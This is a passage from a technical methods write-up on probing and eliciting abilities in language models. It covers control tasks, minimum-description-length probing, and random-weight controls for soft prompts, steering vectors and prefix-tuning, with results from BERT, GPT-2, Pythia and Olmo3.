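Accuracy at the end of training hides how hard the probe had to work to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both with the prequential code length. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the tags and she wants to send them to Bob. She sends a small first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on the tags sent so far, use it to encode the next block more briefly, and repeat until Bob has all of them:

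$$L = m \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J} \; \sum_{w \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(\text{tag}_w \mid h_w)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tags in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible tags, and $B_2$ to $B_J$ are the later blocks. For each word $w$ in block $B_j$, $q_{j-1}$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks assigns to the word's correct tag, given its hidden state $h_w$. Sending a tag takes 0.15 bits if the probe predicts it with 90% probability and about 5.5 bits if the probe can only guess. The whole message is therefore short when the probe learns the pattern early.

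On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's MLP scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. Sending the tags without a probe would take roughly 5,100 kilobits. So even the random tags compress well, but the probe has to learn them word by word, and its mistakes add many bits to the code until late in the process.

Voita and Titov point out that reducing the probe's data, as Zhang and Bowman did, or its size, as Hewitt and Liang did, penalises effort indirectly. Code length penalises effort directly, and it stayed stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy did not.

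Their figures also give a reason for caution about selectivity. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, a selectivity of −2.6. Yet the real tags had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random tags. The probe probably scored higher on the random tags because it had only one tag to remember for each word.

### Control functions and the case for stronger probes

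In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that control tasks give each word a fixed, random tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible solution is then a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag is right for 13% of those, this table scores 97.4% without learning any parameters.

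They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising. Knowing a language involves memorising words, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise poorly.

Their most fundamental objection is that extracting a property and learning to predict it are the same thing. They define what a representation $R$ contains about a label $T$ as the mutual information between them:

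$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation $R$ is known. A probe's average error in bits is never lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so a better probe always gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

Pimentel and colleagues still want a baseline, so they replace control tasks with control functions. A control function $c$ leaves the labels alone and removes information from the representation. Processing a representation cannot add information about the label, so the difference can't be negative in principle:

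$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" probed a multilingual version of BERT, an early transformer language model, in eleven languages. Its control functions replaced BERT's vector for a word in context with a vector that is the same in every sentence. The gain from using BERT's vectors instead therefore measures what context adds. For English parts of speech, BERT's vectors reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23, while ready-made fastText word vectors reduced it to 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations between words, it won in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

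Some estimated gains were negative, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which can make the information in BERT's vectors harder to extract than that in simpler vectors. The theory also implies that if every word in every sentence gets a unique vector, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text. A researcher using a perfect probe would then learn about the language but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should focus on how easy the information is to extract, and that ease of extraction needs a formal definition.

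An evaluator needs to know how easily information can be extracted, as in the earlier example of the chess position, so the argument for ever stronger probes has limited force here. The objection to unambiguous tags is more convincing, because selectivity subtracts too much when the control is easier than the real task in some respect.

Researchers now use both types of control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels in one control and replaces the hidden states with counts of short character sequences from the text in another. If a probe does as well on those counts as on the hidden states, its score is weak evidence about the model.

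### A control task on a network that knows nothing

In the plain reading of selectivity, the control score measures what the probe can learn by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by running a control task on a network with random weights.

They wanted to do without a separate probe. In their method, the researcher gives GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word or phrase to classify, and reads the answer from the model's own next-token prediction. Each label has a new symbol, whose random embedding stays fixed. The only thing they train is a prefix, a close relative of the soft prompt, with 200 artificial tokens for the part-of-speech task. They compared it with linear and MLP probes, on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its parameters reset at random. These are the accuracies on the real part-of-speech tags and on a random tag for each word:

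| What they trained | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix does worst of the three on one control and best on the other. On trained GPT-2, its selectivity is 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it barely beats always giving the most common tag, which scores 12.6% on the real task, so by that standard it learns the least on its own.

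Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by concluding that the control score also depends on the underlying network. If it reflected only what the trained part could learn, it would be about the same on any network. But when they removed GPT-2's training, the score fell by 67 points for the prefix, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe.

The information about which word has which random tag must have come from the labels, because GPT-2 could not have already contained it. But the prefix needed a trained network to use that information, presumably because a trained network can recognise a word and connect it with something earlier in its input. The control task still shows, as intended, that the method can store new information, but it doesn't show that the method can retrieve and apply that information without a trained network.

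Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous too, because it may mean that the probe is powerful or that the network makes words unusually easy to tell apart, which helps on the random tags. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout pretraining for two properties of sentence structure in two Pythia language models. This was partly because word identity was easy to read from the hidden states and the control labels depended only on word identity. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily as the models trained, so the trend gave information that the level did not.

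The same work found that control scores changed very little during pretraining compared with real scores, which is in some tension with Li and colleagues. Hewitt and Liang's results go in the opposite direction, since their linear probe did better on random tags with the untrained LSTM than with ELMo. However, that LSTM still received ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset everything. A prefix may also train poorly on a random network for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that the network's noise hinders learning, and they trained for only one pass through the data. The control score probably depends modestly on the network for most outside probes and much more for a probe that works from inside it.

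### Selectivity in current research

Researchers still use control tasks despite these problems. Barez and colleagues put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing studies, ahead of using the simplest adequate probe and testing whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

A good control preserves any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control,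 by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

By contrast, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer from A to D. One question's random answer doesn't help predict another's, so even a probe that can memorise many answers should score about 25% on questions outside the training set. Subtracting the control score then removes little more than chance accuracy, and the control can't measure how well the probe memorises.

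### When the trained part writes to the model

A probe reads a hidden state and produces the answer itself. A steering vector changes a hidden state, and the rest of the frozen network produces the answer:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{probe}} = g_\phi(h) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}_{\text{steer}} = F(h + \alpha v)$$

The evaluator trains $g_\phi$ in one case and $v$ in the other, while $F$ stands for all the layers after the intervention. Success in one case does not imply success in the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. On a task about the colours of objects, MLP probes seemed to succeed in all six models, but probes trained on control labels did as well or better. In the base Llama model, the real probe scored 82% and the control probe 88%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well without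 reading anything specific to the object. None of the decoders tested could recover the task from the activations, but function vectors could steer most of the models to perform it.

The best layer to probe may also differ from the best layer to intervene on. In *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a small Pythia model learned to track how deeply brackets were nested. A probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction had the largest effect at layer 7, where it reduced accuracy by about 30 points, with wide variation between runs. Deleting a random direction at layer 7 reduced accuracy by 0.4 points.

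Jiang also found that deleting a probe's direction does not remove the information, because a newly trained probe recovers the original accuracy from what is left. This matters to evaluators who remove a representation to test the mechanism behind a gain. Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance or a fixed budget runs out, and to compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

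The larger difference between probes and interventions is in how much computation they can use. Researchers can limit a probe's computation by making it linear, so that it has to get from the hidden state to the answer in a single step. Shortening a steering vector or a soft prompt limits how much information it can hold, but the layers that process it, which for a soft prompt means the whole network, can still compute as much as before. Those layers can recognise words, compare them and combine the results, and a small change to their input may redirect all of that computation.

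When evaluators use control tasks for interventions, the control score measures what the intervention and the frozen network can learn together. Running the same intervention on a random-weight model removes the pretrained network's contribution to that learning, but it also removes any ability the network already had, so a collapse in the score doesn't show which of the two mattered. The score of Li and colleagues' prefix on randomly assigned tags fell from 74.5% with GPT-2 to 7.7% with a random-weight model. An evaluator who looked only at that fall might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 had already learned the random tags before the intervention.

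## Running the same intervention on a model with random weights

A random-weight model has learned nothing from text. If an intervention makes it answer questions correctly, the answers must come from the data used to fit the intervention, from the network's architecture or from lucky guesses. A high score on this control is fairly easy to interpret, but a low score is harder because the intervention may have needed trained parts that the model lacks, as probably happened with Li and colleagues' prefix, or the optimiser may have failed to find a good solution.

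### The procedure

The evaluator keeps the data, the scoring program and the size of the intervention the same as in the real run, and changes the network:

1. Draw new values for every parameter, in the way the developer set them before training. In a milder variant, redraw only the embeddings and keep the trained layers.
2. Freeze the network and fit a new intervention to it. Reusing the vector from the trained model tests very little, because its direction has no particular meaning in the new network.
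3. Search again for the learning rate, the number of steps and, for a steering vector, the strength. Try at least as many settings as in the real run, and choose between them on questions outside the test set.
4. Repeat with several random seeds, both for the network's weights and for the intervention's starting values.
5. Score the random network without any intervention, to get its own baseline.
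6. Score two methods that use no language model: always giving the most common answer in the fitting data, and a simple classifier trained on that data.
7. Keep the answer to each question as well as the totals.

The separate search matters because activations in a random network can be much larger or smaller than in a trained one. A learning rate that suits one network may barely change the other's output or make fitting unstable.

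The most-common-answer score is also a quick way to check the optimiser. A working optimiser should at least be able to make the network give the most common answer every time, so if the fitted intervention scores well below that baseline, it has probably failed to train.

### Recovering "facts" from an untrained BERT

In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) ran both versions of this control on LAMA, a benchmark of about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, such as place of birth. BERT has to supply a missing word, for example "Florence" in "Dante was born in Florence". With one handwritten template per relation, BERT got 31.1% right.

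Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the template's words with a soft prompt, which they fitted to 800 other facts about the same relation, holding back 200 more for development. The fitting minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P\big(o \mid t_r(s)\big)$$

Here $D_r$ is the set of fitting facts for relation $r$, $s$ is the subject (Dante), $o$ is the answer (Florence), and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with the subject filled in. The score rose to 48.6%, and none of the fitting facts were in LAMA, which could suggest that BERT had stored many more facts than the handwritten templates revealed.

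That conclusion assumes that facts about some people reveal nothing about other people. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption with two very simple models that had seen only the fitting facts. The first always gave the most common answer for the relation and scored 17.3%. This works surprisingly well on some relations: for "continent", 72% of the answers are Antarctica. The second was a Naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words $w_i$ in the subject's name:

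$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o} \; P(o \mid r)\prod_{i} P(o \mid w_i)$$

It scored 24.6%. For "manufacturer" it reached 62.0%, because car names often include the maker. For "member of", it apparently learned that anything with "football" in its name is likely to belong to FIFA.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether prompts could exploit such patterns too by optimising them on two BERT models, one with all its parameters reinitialised at random and one with only its embeddings reinitialised. Averaged over the relations, OptiPrompt scored 16.6% on the first model and 20.3% on the second. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real tokens instead of free vectors, scored 0% and 4.0%. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 21.0% and 25.8%, so the data contained patterns that the prompts did not exploit.

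The averages hide very different cases:

| Relation | Trained BERT, handwritten | Trained BERT, OptiPrompt | Random embeddings, OptiPrompt | All random, OptiPrompt | All random, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 0.8 | 63.6 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Position played | 0.5 | 44.0 | 41.6 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Administrative region | 23.3 | 41.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Member of | 67.1 | 64.0 | 45.8 | 2.2 | 56.4 |

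OptiPrompt gains 63 points on genre, but answering "jazz" every time would score about 55%. Its 18-point gain on administrative regions is much better evidence of stored knowledge, because none of the controls scored above 3% there. The tuned prompt may only have led BERT to name a region where it would otherwise have named a country.

"Member of" shows that a random-weight control can miss a pattern in the fitting data. The soft prompt on the fully random network scored 2.2%, the same as always giving the most common answer. But fine-tuning the same kind of network reached 56.4%, so the data held a strong pattern that the prompt couldn't exploit on a random network.

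Resetting only the embeddings is a less severe test. Each word still has its own consistent vector, so the optimiser can associate words in a name with answers, but the vector no longer reflects what the word means. The layers above the embeddings keep their trained weights. On the relation "named after", fine-tuning scored 50.8% with random embeddings and 1.6% with all weights random. Many of the answers are words from the subject's own name, as with Milwaukee Mitchell International Airport, and the trained layers may already have been good at copying.

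### Why subtracting the control's gain can mislead

OptiPrompt's gain on trained BERT was 17.5 points. A random BERT with a handwritten template would score close to zero, because it picks almost arbitrarily from thousands of words. OptiPrompt's gain on the random network was therefore about 16.6 points, and subtracting this from the gain on trained BERT leaves a net gain of less than one point. With random embeddings, the net gain is negative.

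This does not show that the prompt elicited nothing. Much of the random network's gain came from learning which words are plausible answers, and trained BERT could often pick plausible words with the handwritten template. Comparing final scores instead overstates what the prompt elicited, because the 32-point difference between 48.6% and 16.6% includes many facts BERT had already supplied without any optimisation.

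*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which split activations into simpler features, reports a similar problem. A random network scored higher than a trained one on a measure based on how much changing the features affects a probe. But probes on the random network started from lower accuracy, and *SAEBench* warns that comparing the two scores directly may mislead.

Net gain is useful when the trained network and the random-weight network start near the same guessing rate, as they might on a four-option test. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to look at which questions each network gets right.

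### Separating predictable facts from the rest

Zhong and colleagues did this by calling a fact "easy" if the Naive Bayes classifier or either of the fine-tuned random networks could predict it. That gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. Trained BERT then scored as follows:

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

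OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points over the handwritten templates on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. Given the number of facts in each group, a little under two-thirds of its total gain came from the easy facts, which a model could have predicted from the fitting data alone.

The 8.7 points are better evidence of elicited knowledge than the original 17.5, but they may still be too high, because a stronger classifier might predict some of the hard facts as well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The figure may also be too low, because BERT could have stored many of the easy facts, and because a tuned prompt that favours common answers will tend to do badly on the hard ones. For example, OptiPrompt led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

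This bias can even hide knowledge. On the "member of" relation, OptiPrompt raised accuracy on easy facts from 87.1% to 95.0% but lowered it on hard facts from 34.9% to 14.0%. Total accuracy barely changed, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed both the pattern the prompt learned and the facts it stopped BERT from recalling.

### "Language models know more than we realized"

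Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, found similar gains but interpreted them very differently. They optimised mixtures of soft prompts, and sometimes also small changes at every layer. Starting from prompts that earlier researchers had mined from text, they raised accuracy from 34.1% to 50.7% on the smaller BERT and from 39.4% to 51.6% on the larger one. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated the factual knowledge in language models, and that this knowledge was easy to elicit.

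They did not run the method on a model with random weights. They did start some prompts from random vectors, and these worked nearly as well as prompts started from mined ones. They took this as a sign that the knowledge was easy to reach. But this is a different test, because the model itself was still trained. If the optimiser can learn common answers from the fitting data, it should also do well from a random start, so the result is consistent with both elicited and taught ability.

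In another, more informative experiment, Qin and Eisner repeated the fitting with training and test facts that had no answers in common, so learning which answers were common could no longer help. The gains fell from 16.6 points to 4.1 on the smaller BERT and from 12.2 to 3.2 on the larger. Some of the fall may have come from prompts that had learned to favour the training answers, which were now always wrong. The new test facts were also harder for the mined prompts.

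Still, earlier prompts probably did miss some of what BERT had stored, as Qin and Eisner claimed, and the results of Zhong and colleagues also support this. The gains of 12 to 17 points are a poor measure of how much the earlier prompts missed, because both groups fitted their prompts to data from the same collection, with the same regularities.

### Random and pretrained Olmo3

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on a much larger and more recent model, as part of their work on task complexity. They took random and pretrained versions of Olmo3-7B and adapted both with the same set of methods, ranging from a few examples in the prompt to fine-tuning every weight. These are the best scores they reached:

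| Test | Random Olmo3-7B | Pretrained Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 1.1 | 67.6 |
| IFEval, following explicit instructions | 26.6 | 68.5 |

Most of these methods change the weights, so they go beyond the white-box interventions an evaluator would run. Even after training on 395,000 problems, the random model got almost nothing right on GSM8K. This result is more striking because fine-tuning can teach a random network far more than a soft prompt can.

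The random model's 26.6% on IFEval probably reflects the grading more than the model. IFEval attaches rules to ordinary requests, such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas", and a program checks whether the reply obeys them. A string of meaningless lowercase words obeys both. GSM8K requires one particular number, which a model will rarely produce by accident. It is therefore worth checking which IFEval rules the random model passed before attributing its score to the training data.

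The gap of 66.5 points on GSM8K shows that pretraining mattered a lot, but not that pretrained Olmo3 could already solve the problems. It may have learned to solve them in pretraining, or it may have learned English and basic arithmetic then and the rest from the 395,000 examples, and the control can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The training settings may also have held the random model back. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ for fine-tuning the full model. These are sensible for a pretrained model, but developers usually train new networks at considerably higher rates. A wider search might well raise the 1.1%, though it seems very unlikely to bring it anywhere near 67.6%.

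### When the optimiser fails

In research on image classifiers, one control looked conclusive but later turned out not to be. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, optimised a frame of pixels around a small picture of a handwritten digit so that a network trained on photographs would classify the digits, with ten of its existing labels standing for 0 to 9. The weights stayed frozen, so the frame worked much like a soft prompt.

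Reprogramming classified 95–98% of test digits correctly on six trained networks. On untrained versions of the same networks, it scored between 10% (the guessing rate) and 45% on five and 93% on the sixth. Later researchers wrote that reprogramming usually fails on untrained networks. The low scores surprised Elsayed and his co-authors, who suspected a mundane cause such as badly scaled random weights.

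*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) repeated Elsayed and colleagues' experiment on six untrained architectures, with carefully chosen initial values for the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. Enlarging the digit image and blending it with the optimised pixels worked better than surrounding it with a frame of them. With some settings, all six untrained networks came fairly close to the accuracy that Elsayed and colleagues had reported for trained ones. Englert and Lazić also proved, for a simple type of network and task, that inputs exist that can reprogram a network with random weights.

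Even a real failure on untrained networks would not show that the trained ones already had the ability. Elsayed and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of the digits, so that they no longer looked like anything in a photograph, and the trained networks still classified about 97% of them correctly. Training on photographs of animals and household objects would not teach a network to read scrambled digits, so the optimised frame must have supplied the rule, even if it needed trained layers to carry it out.

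AutoPrompt's 0% on the fully random BERT is a similar warning for language models, because AutoPrompt, like OptiPrompt, does learn from its fitting data. On trained BERT, it gained 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. For six relations, its prompts made BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for "position held" produced "bishop" for every person. The random network was probably too hard for AutoPrompt to optimise. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 17.3%, far above AutoPrompt's 0%, so the quick check described earlier would have caught the problem.

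If a control scores near the floor, the evaluator can do a few things before relying on it:

- Check that the error on the fitting data fell. If it didn't, the optimiser failed, and the test score means little.
- Fit the intervention to a trivial task, such as always giving one particular answer.
- Widen the search and change the scale of the random weights.
- Fine-tune all the weights of the random network on the same data, as Zhong and colleagues did, to see how much a less restricted method can learn.

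A control that stays at the floor after all this makes it less likely that simple patterns in the fitting data explain the gain.

### Controls between random and fully trained

A random-weight model removes all the effects of training, whereas partial resets remove only some of them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several resets on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that in many settings, common quality scores for sparse autoencoders didn't separate trained networks from random ones.

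Heap and colleagues gave one network the weights Pythia had at the start of training. For another, they drew new weights at random but matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix. On several measures, the matched network resembled the trained one more closely than the network with the starting weights did. The researchers suspect that this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. An evaluator fitting a steering vector can use matched weights to rule out a difference in weight size as a reason the optimiser might fail.

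Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix goes slightly further, because it also keeps any unusually large values. The main options are:

| Network | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting weights | Architecture and initial scale | Everything learned |
| Redrawn weights with matched mean and variance | Typical size of the weights in each trained matrix | Learned structure and unusual values |
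| Weights shuffled within each matrix | Every individual value | The arrangement of the values |
| Trained embeddings, other weights redrawn | Information about individual words | Learned processing of those words |
| Random embeddings, other weights trained | General machinery, such as copying | Word meanings |
| Early training checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Abilities it learned later |

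Two of these networks can reach similar scores in different ways. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every depth they examined. In the trained model, features in later layers were less tied to particular words. If a soft prompt scores 30% on both a shuffled and a trained network, it may rely on words in the question in one network and on something more abstract in the other. The saved answers would help to show this, for instance if rewording the questions lowered the score on only one network.

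An early checkpoint is probably the most useful of these controls for a complex skill, because it can handle ordinary language well and still fail at, say, multi-step mathematics. If the intervention produces the same gain on that checkpoint as on the final model, the gain probably didn't come from later training. If it helps only the final model, the gain depends on something learned in between, though that could be a general ability to follow the intervention rather than the tested skill. Outside evaluators can run this comparison only if the developer provides checkpoints, as Pythia's and Olmo's developers do. They also have to establish that the early model lacks the skill. A low score without the intervention isn't enough, because the early model, like the final one, may have a skill it doesn't show.

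## What untrained transformers can be made to do through their inputs

How high a random-weight control can score depends on the task and on which inputs the evaluator optimises. On a BERT with random weights, OptiPrompt did no better than always giving the most common answer. But an untrained transformer can add ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy if its embeddings are optimised.

### Random layers with trained embeddings

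Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the attention and feed-forward layers of small transformers at their random starting values. They trained only the token embeddings, the position embeddings (a vector for each place in the sequence, added to the token's vector) and the unembedding, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction. The models had two layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers, about 25 million frozen parameters and between 90,000 and 627,000 trained ones.

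They used four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** add two numbers from 0 to 198 and give the remainder after dividing by 199. The model trained on 95% of all pairs, and the test used the rest.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then give the value for one of the markers. After "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the answer is 2.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, written with the units first.
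- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

These are the median test accuracies over ten runs, with "width" meaning the length of the hidden states:

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained transformer, width 1,024 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
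| Needle in a haystack | 100.0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Decimal addition | 100.0 | 26.6 | 100.0 | 53.0 |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100.0 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100.0 |

The parenthesis result is weaker evidence than the others, because a transformer still scored 97.3% on parentheses when Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain running sum. With the same change, it scored only 17.7% on the needle task and 26.4% on decimal addition.

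They also trained only some of the tables:

| What they trained | Modular addition, training pairs | Modular addition, new pairs | Needle | Decimal addition | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding only | 47.9 | 0.4 | 17.7 | 27.3 | 92.3 |
| Token and position embeddings | 68.3 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Token embeddings and unembedding | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 48.5 | 100.0 |

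Training only the unembedding amounts to fitting a linear probe to a random network. On modular addition, a network trained this way memorised almost half of the training pairs but did no better than chance on new ones. Choosing the inputs was enough for the other three tasks. Leaving the position embeddings untrained hurt decimal addition most, presumably because the model has to line up digits by place.

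### How a random network adds

In the model that learned modular addition, the embeddings of the 199 numbers formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. A circle suits the task because adding modulo 199 is like moving around a clock with 199 hours. On the needle task, the random layers showed a two-step attention pattern also seen in trained models. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second, the final marker attended to the matching value.

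Zhong and Andreas attribute this to "subspace selection". Random layers transform different directions in hidden-state space differently. With 1,024 dimensions available, the optimiser can find a few directions that the layers happen to transform usefully, and place the embeddings there. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings and 64% after the first layer, compared with 42% and 22% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only about 3%, so the computation isn't confined to a few neurons.

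The needle task fits this account less well, because after the first layer, ten directions accounted for only 30% of the variation in the random model, compared with 84% in the trained one. Still, Zhong and Andreas sketch constructions showing that each of the four tasks needs only a fixed number of dimensions, at most six for modular addition.

If this account is right, random transformers should also fail on tasks that need many dimensions at once. To test this, Zhong and Andreas trained embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another. The error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

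Random models also stored arbitrary information poorly. Given 262,144 pairs of numbers with a random answer for each, a fully trained model of width 128 memorised 81% of the answers (2.9 bits per trainable parameter), while a random one with trained embeddings memorised 5% (0.4 bits per trainable parameter). On simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trainable parameters predicted text roughly as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. The stories it generated were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

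### Did the random network already have the ability?

Zhong and Andreas conclude that transformers have some algorithmic capabilities before training, and that suitable inputs give access to them. On this view, the trained embeddings only translate the problem into a form that the random layers can handle.

"Already" is a stretch, because the optimiser saw 95% of the addition table and the circle it built from those examples is itself a substantial part of the solution. The paper's conclusion is also harder to support if latent ability is measured by how much access to the weights shortens the program needed for a task. A few lines of code can generate random weights from a seed, so access to them barely shortens the program for addition. By that measure, the addition is a taught ability that uses random layers as generic parts.

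The result shows that a frozen network can perform a real algorithm on new inputs without being trained to do so. So an evaluator who finds interpretable structure after an intervention, such as a circle of numbers or a familiar attention pattern, can't assume that it came from pretraining.

### Six vectors instead of a whole table

A soft prompt has far fewer adjustable values with which to do this. Twenty vectors of 1,024 numbers contain about 20,000 values, a tenth as many as Zhong and Andreas trained for modular addition. In a language model with 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the embedding table has 131 million values, while a twenty-vector soft prompt has 82,000.

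Embedding tables and soft prompts differ in size, but the more important difference is what they can change. An embedding table determines how every word enters the network, so an optimiser can arrange the numbers' embeddings on a circle. A soft prompt leaves those embeddings unchanged and can influence later computation only through attention.

Even so, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, got good predictions from an untrained transformer with a soft prompt of just six vectors. The network had one layer of width 128, and its task was to predict the next flip of a coin with an unknown bias. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, the best possible prediction is

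$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

so the network has to keep track of the flips in its input. They fitted the prompt to 256,000 sequences of 50 flips. Over 50 flips, the untrained network came close to the best possible predictor, but beyond that its predictions deteriorated rapidly. Increasing the prompt to 25 vectors made no significant difference, and a soft prompt had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

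By contrast, a transformer pretrained on coins of all biases and then given a soft prompt fitted to one particular coin still predicted well up to 200 flips, with only minor losses. The target was easier, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests testing both the real and the random network on inputs longer than any in the fitting data.

Genewein and colleagues expect that soft prompts for untrained networks would do only slightly worse than trained embeddings on the tasks of Zhong and Andreas. This seems optimistic. In their coin-flip task, each flip has only two possible outcomes, so the embeddings need little rearranging, and attention spread evenly over the flips already gives the share of heads. Modular addition has 199 numbers, whose embeddings are in random positions. Li and colleagues also found that, on a random GPT-2, a much longer prefix did barely better than always guessing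 the most common tag.

### Limits on what a prompt can change

Soft prompts would need no control if they could only elicit abilities a model already has. Genewein and colleagues cite Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), who reported that prefix-tuning, which optimises extra attention entries at every layer, can elicit skills present in a pretrained model but can't teach new ones.

The theoretical part of their argument concerns a single attention layer. Suppose $o_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$ without a prefix. Each prefix entry $j$ has a vector $v_j$ and takes a share $\alpha_{ij}$ of the attention at that position. The output becomes

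$$o_i' = \Big(1-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\Big)\,o_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

The prefix weakens the attention layer's original output and adds a mixture of fixed vectors. It doesn't change how the remaining attention is divided among the words of the question, so if the layer attends to the wrong word, the prefix can't redirect it to the right one.

The same limit applies to soft prompts. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that every soft prompt has the same effect on the question as some prefix. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives two examples that share a token but need different outputs at that token. No soft prompt can make a single-layer transformer produce both outputs, because the prompt pushes the output at the shared token in much the same direction in both examples.

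The restriction is weaker in deeper networks. The vectors a prefix adds in one layer change the next layer's inputs, so later layers can attend to different words. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured substantial changes in attention patterns, and longer prefixes produced larger changes. The prefixes still performed badly, so the paper looks for another explanation.

Prompts can sometimes teach a model something new. OptiPrompt taught BERT which answers were common, and six input vectors made an untrained transformer predict coin flips. Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to say what counts as a new skill for a large model because its training data covers so much.

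### A prompt that stores its training examples

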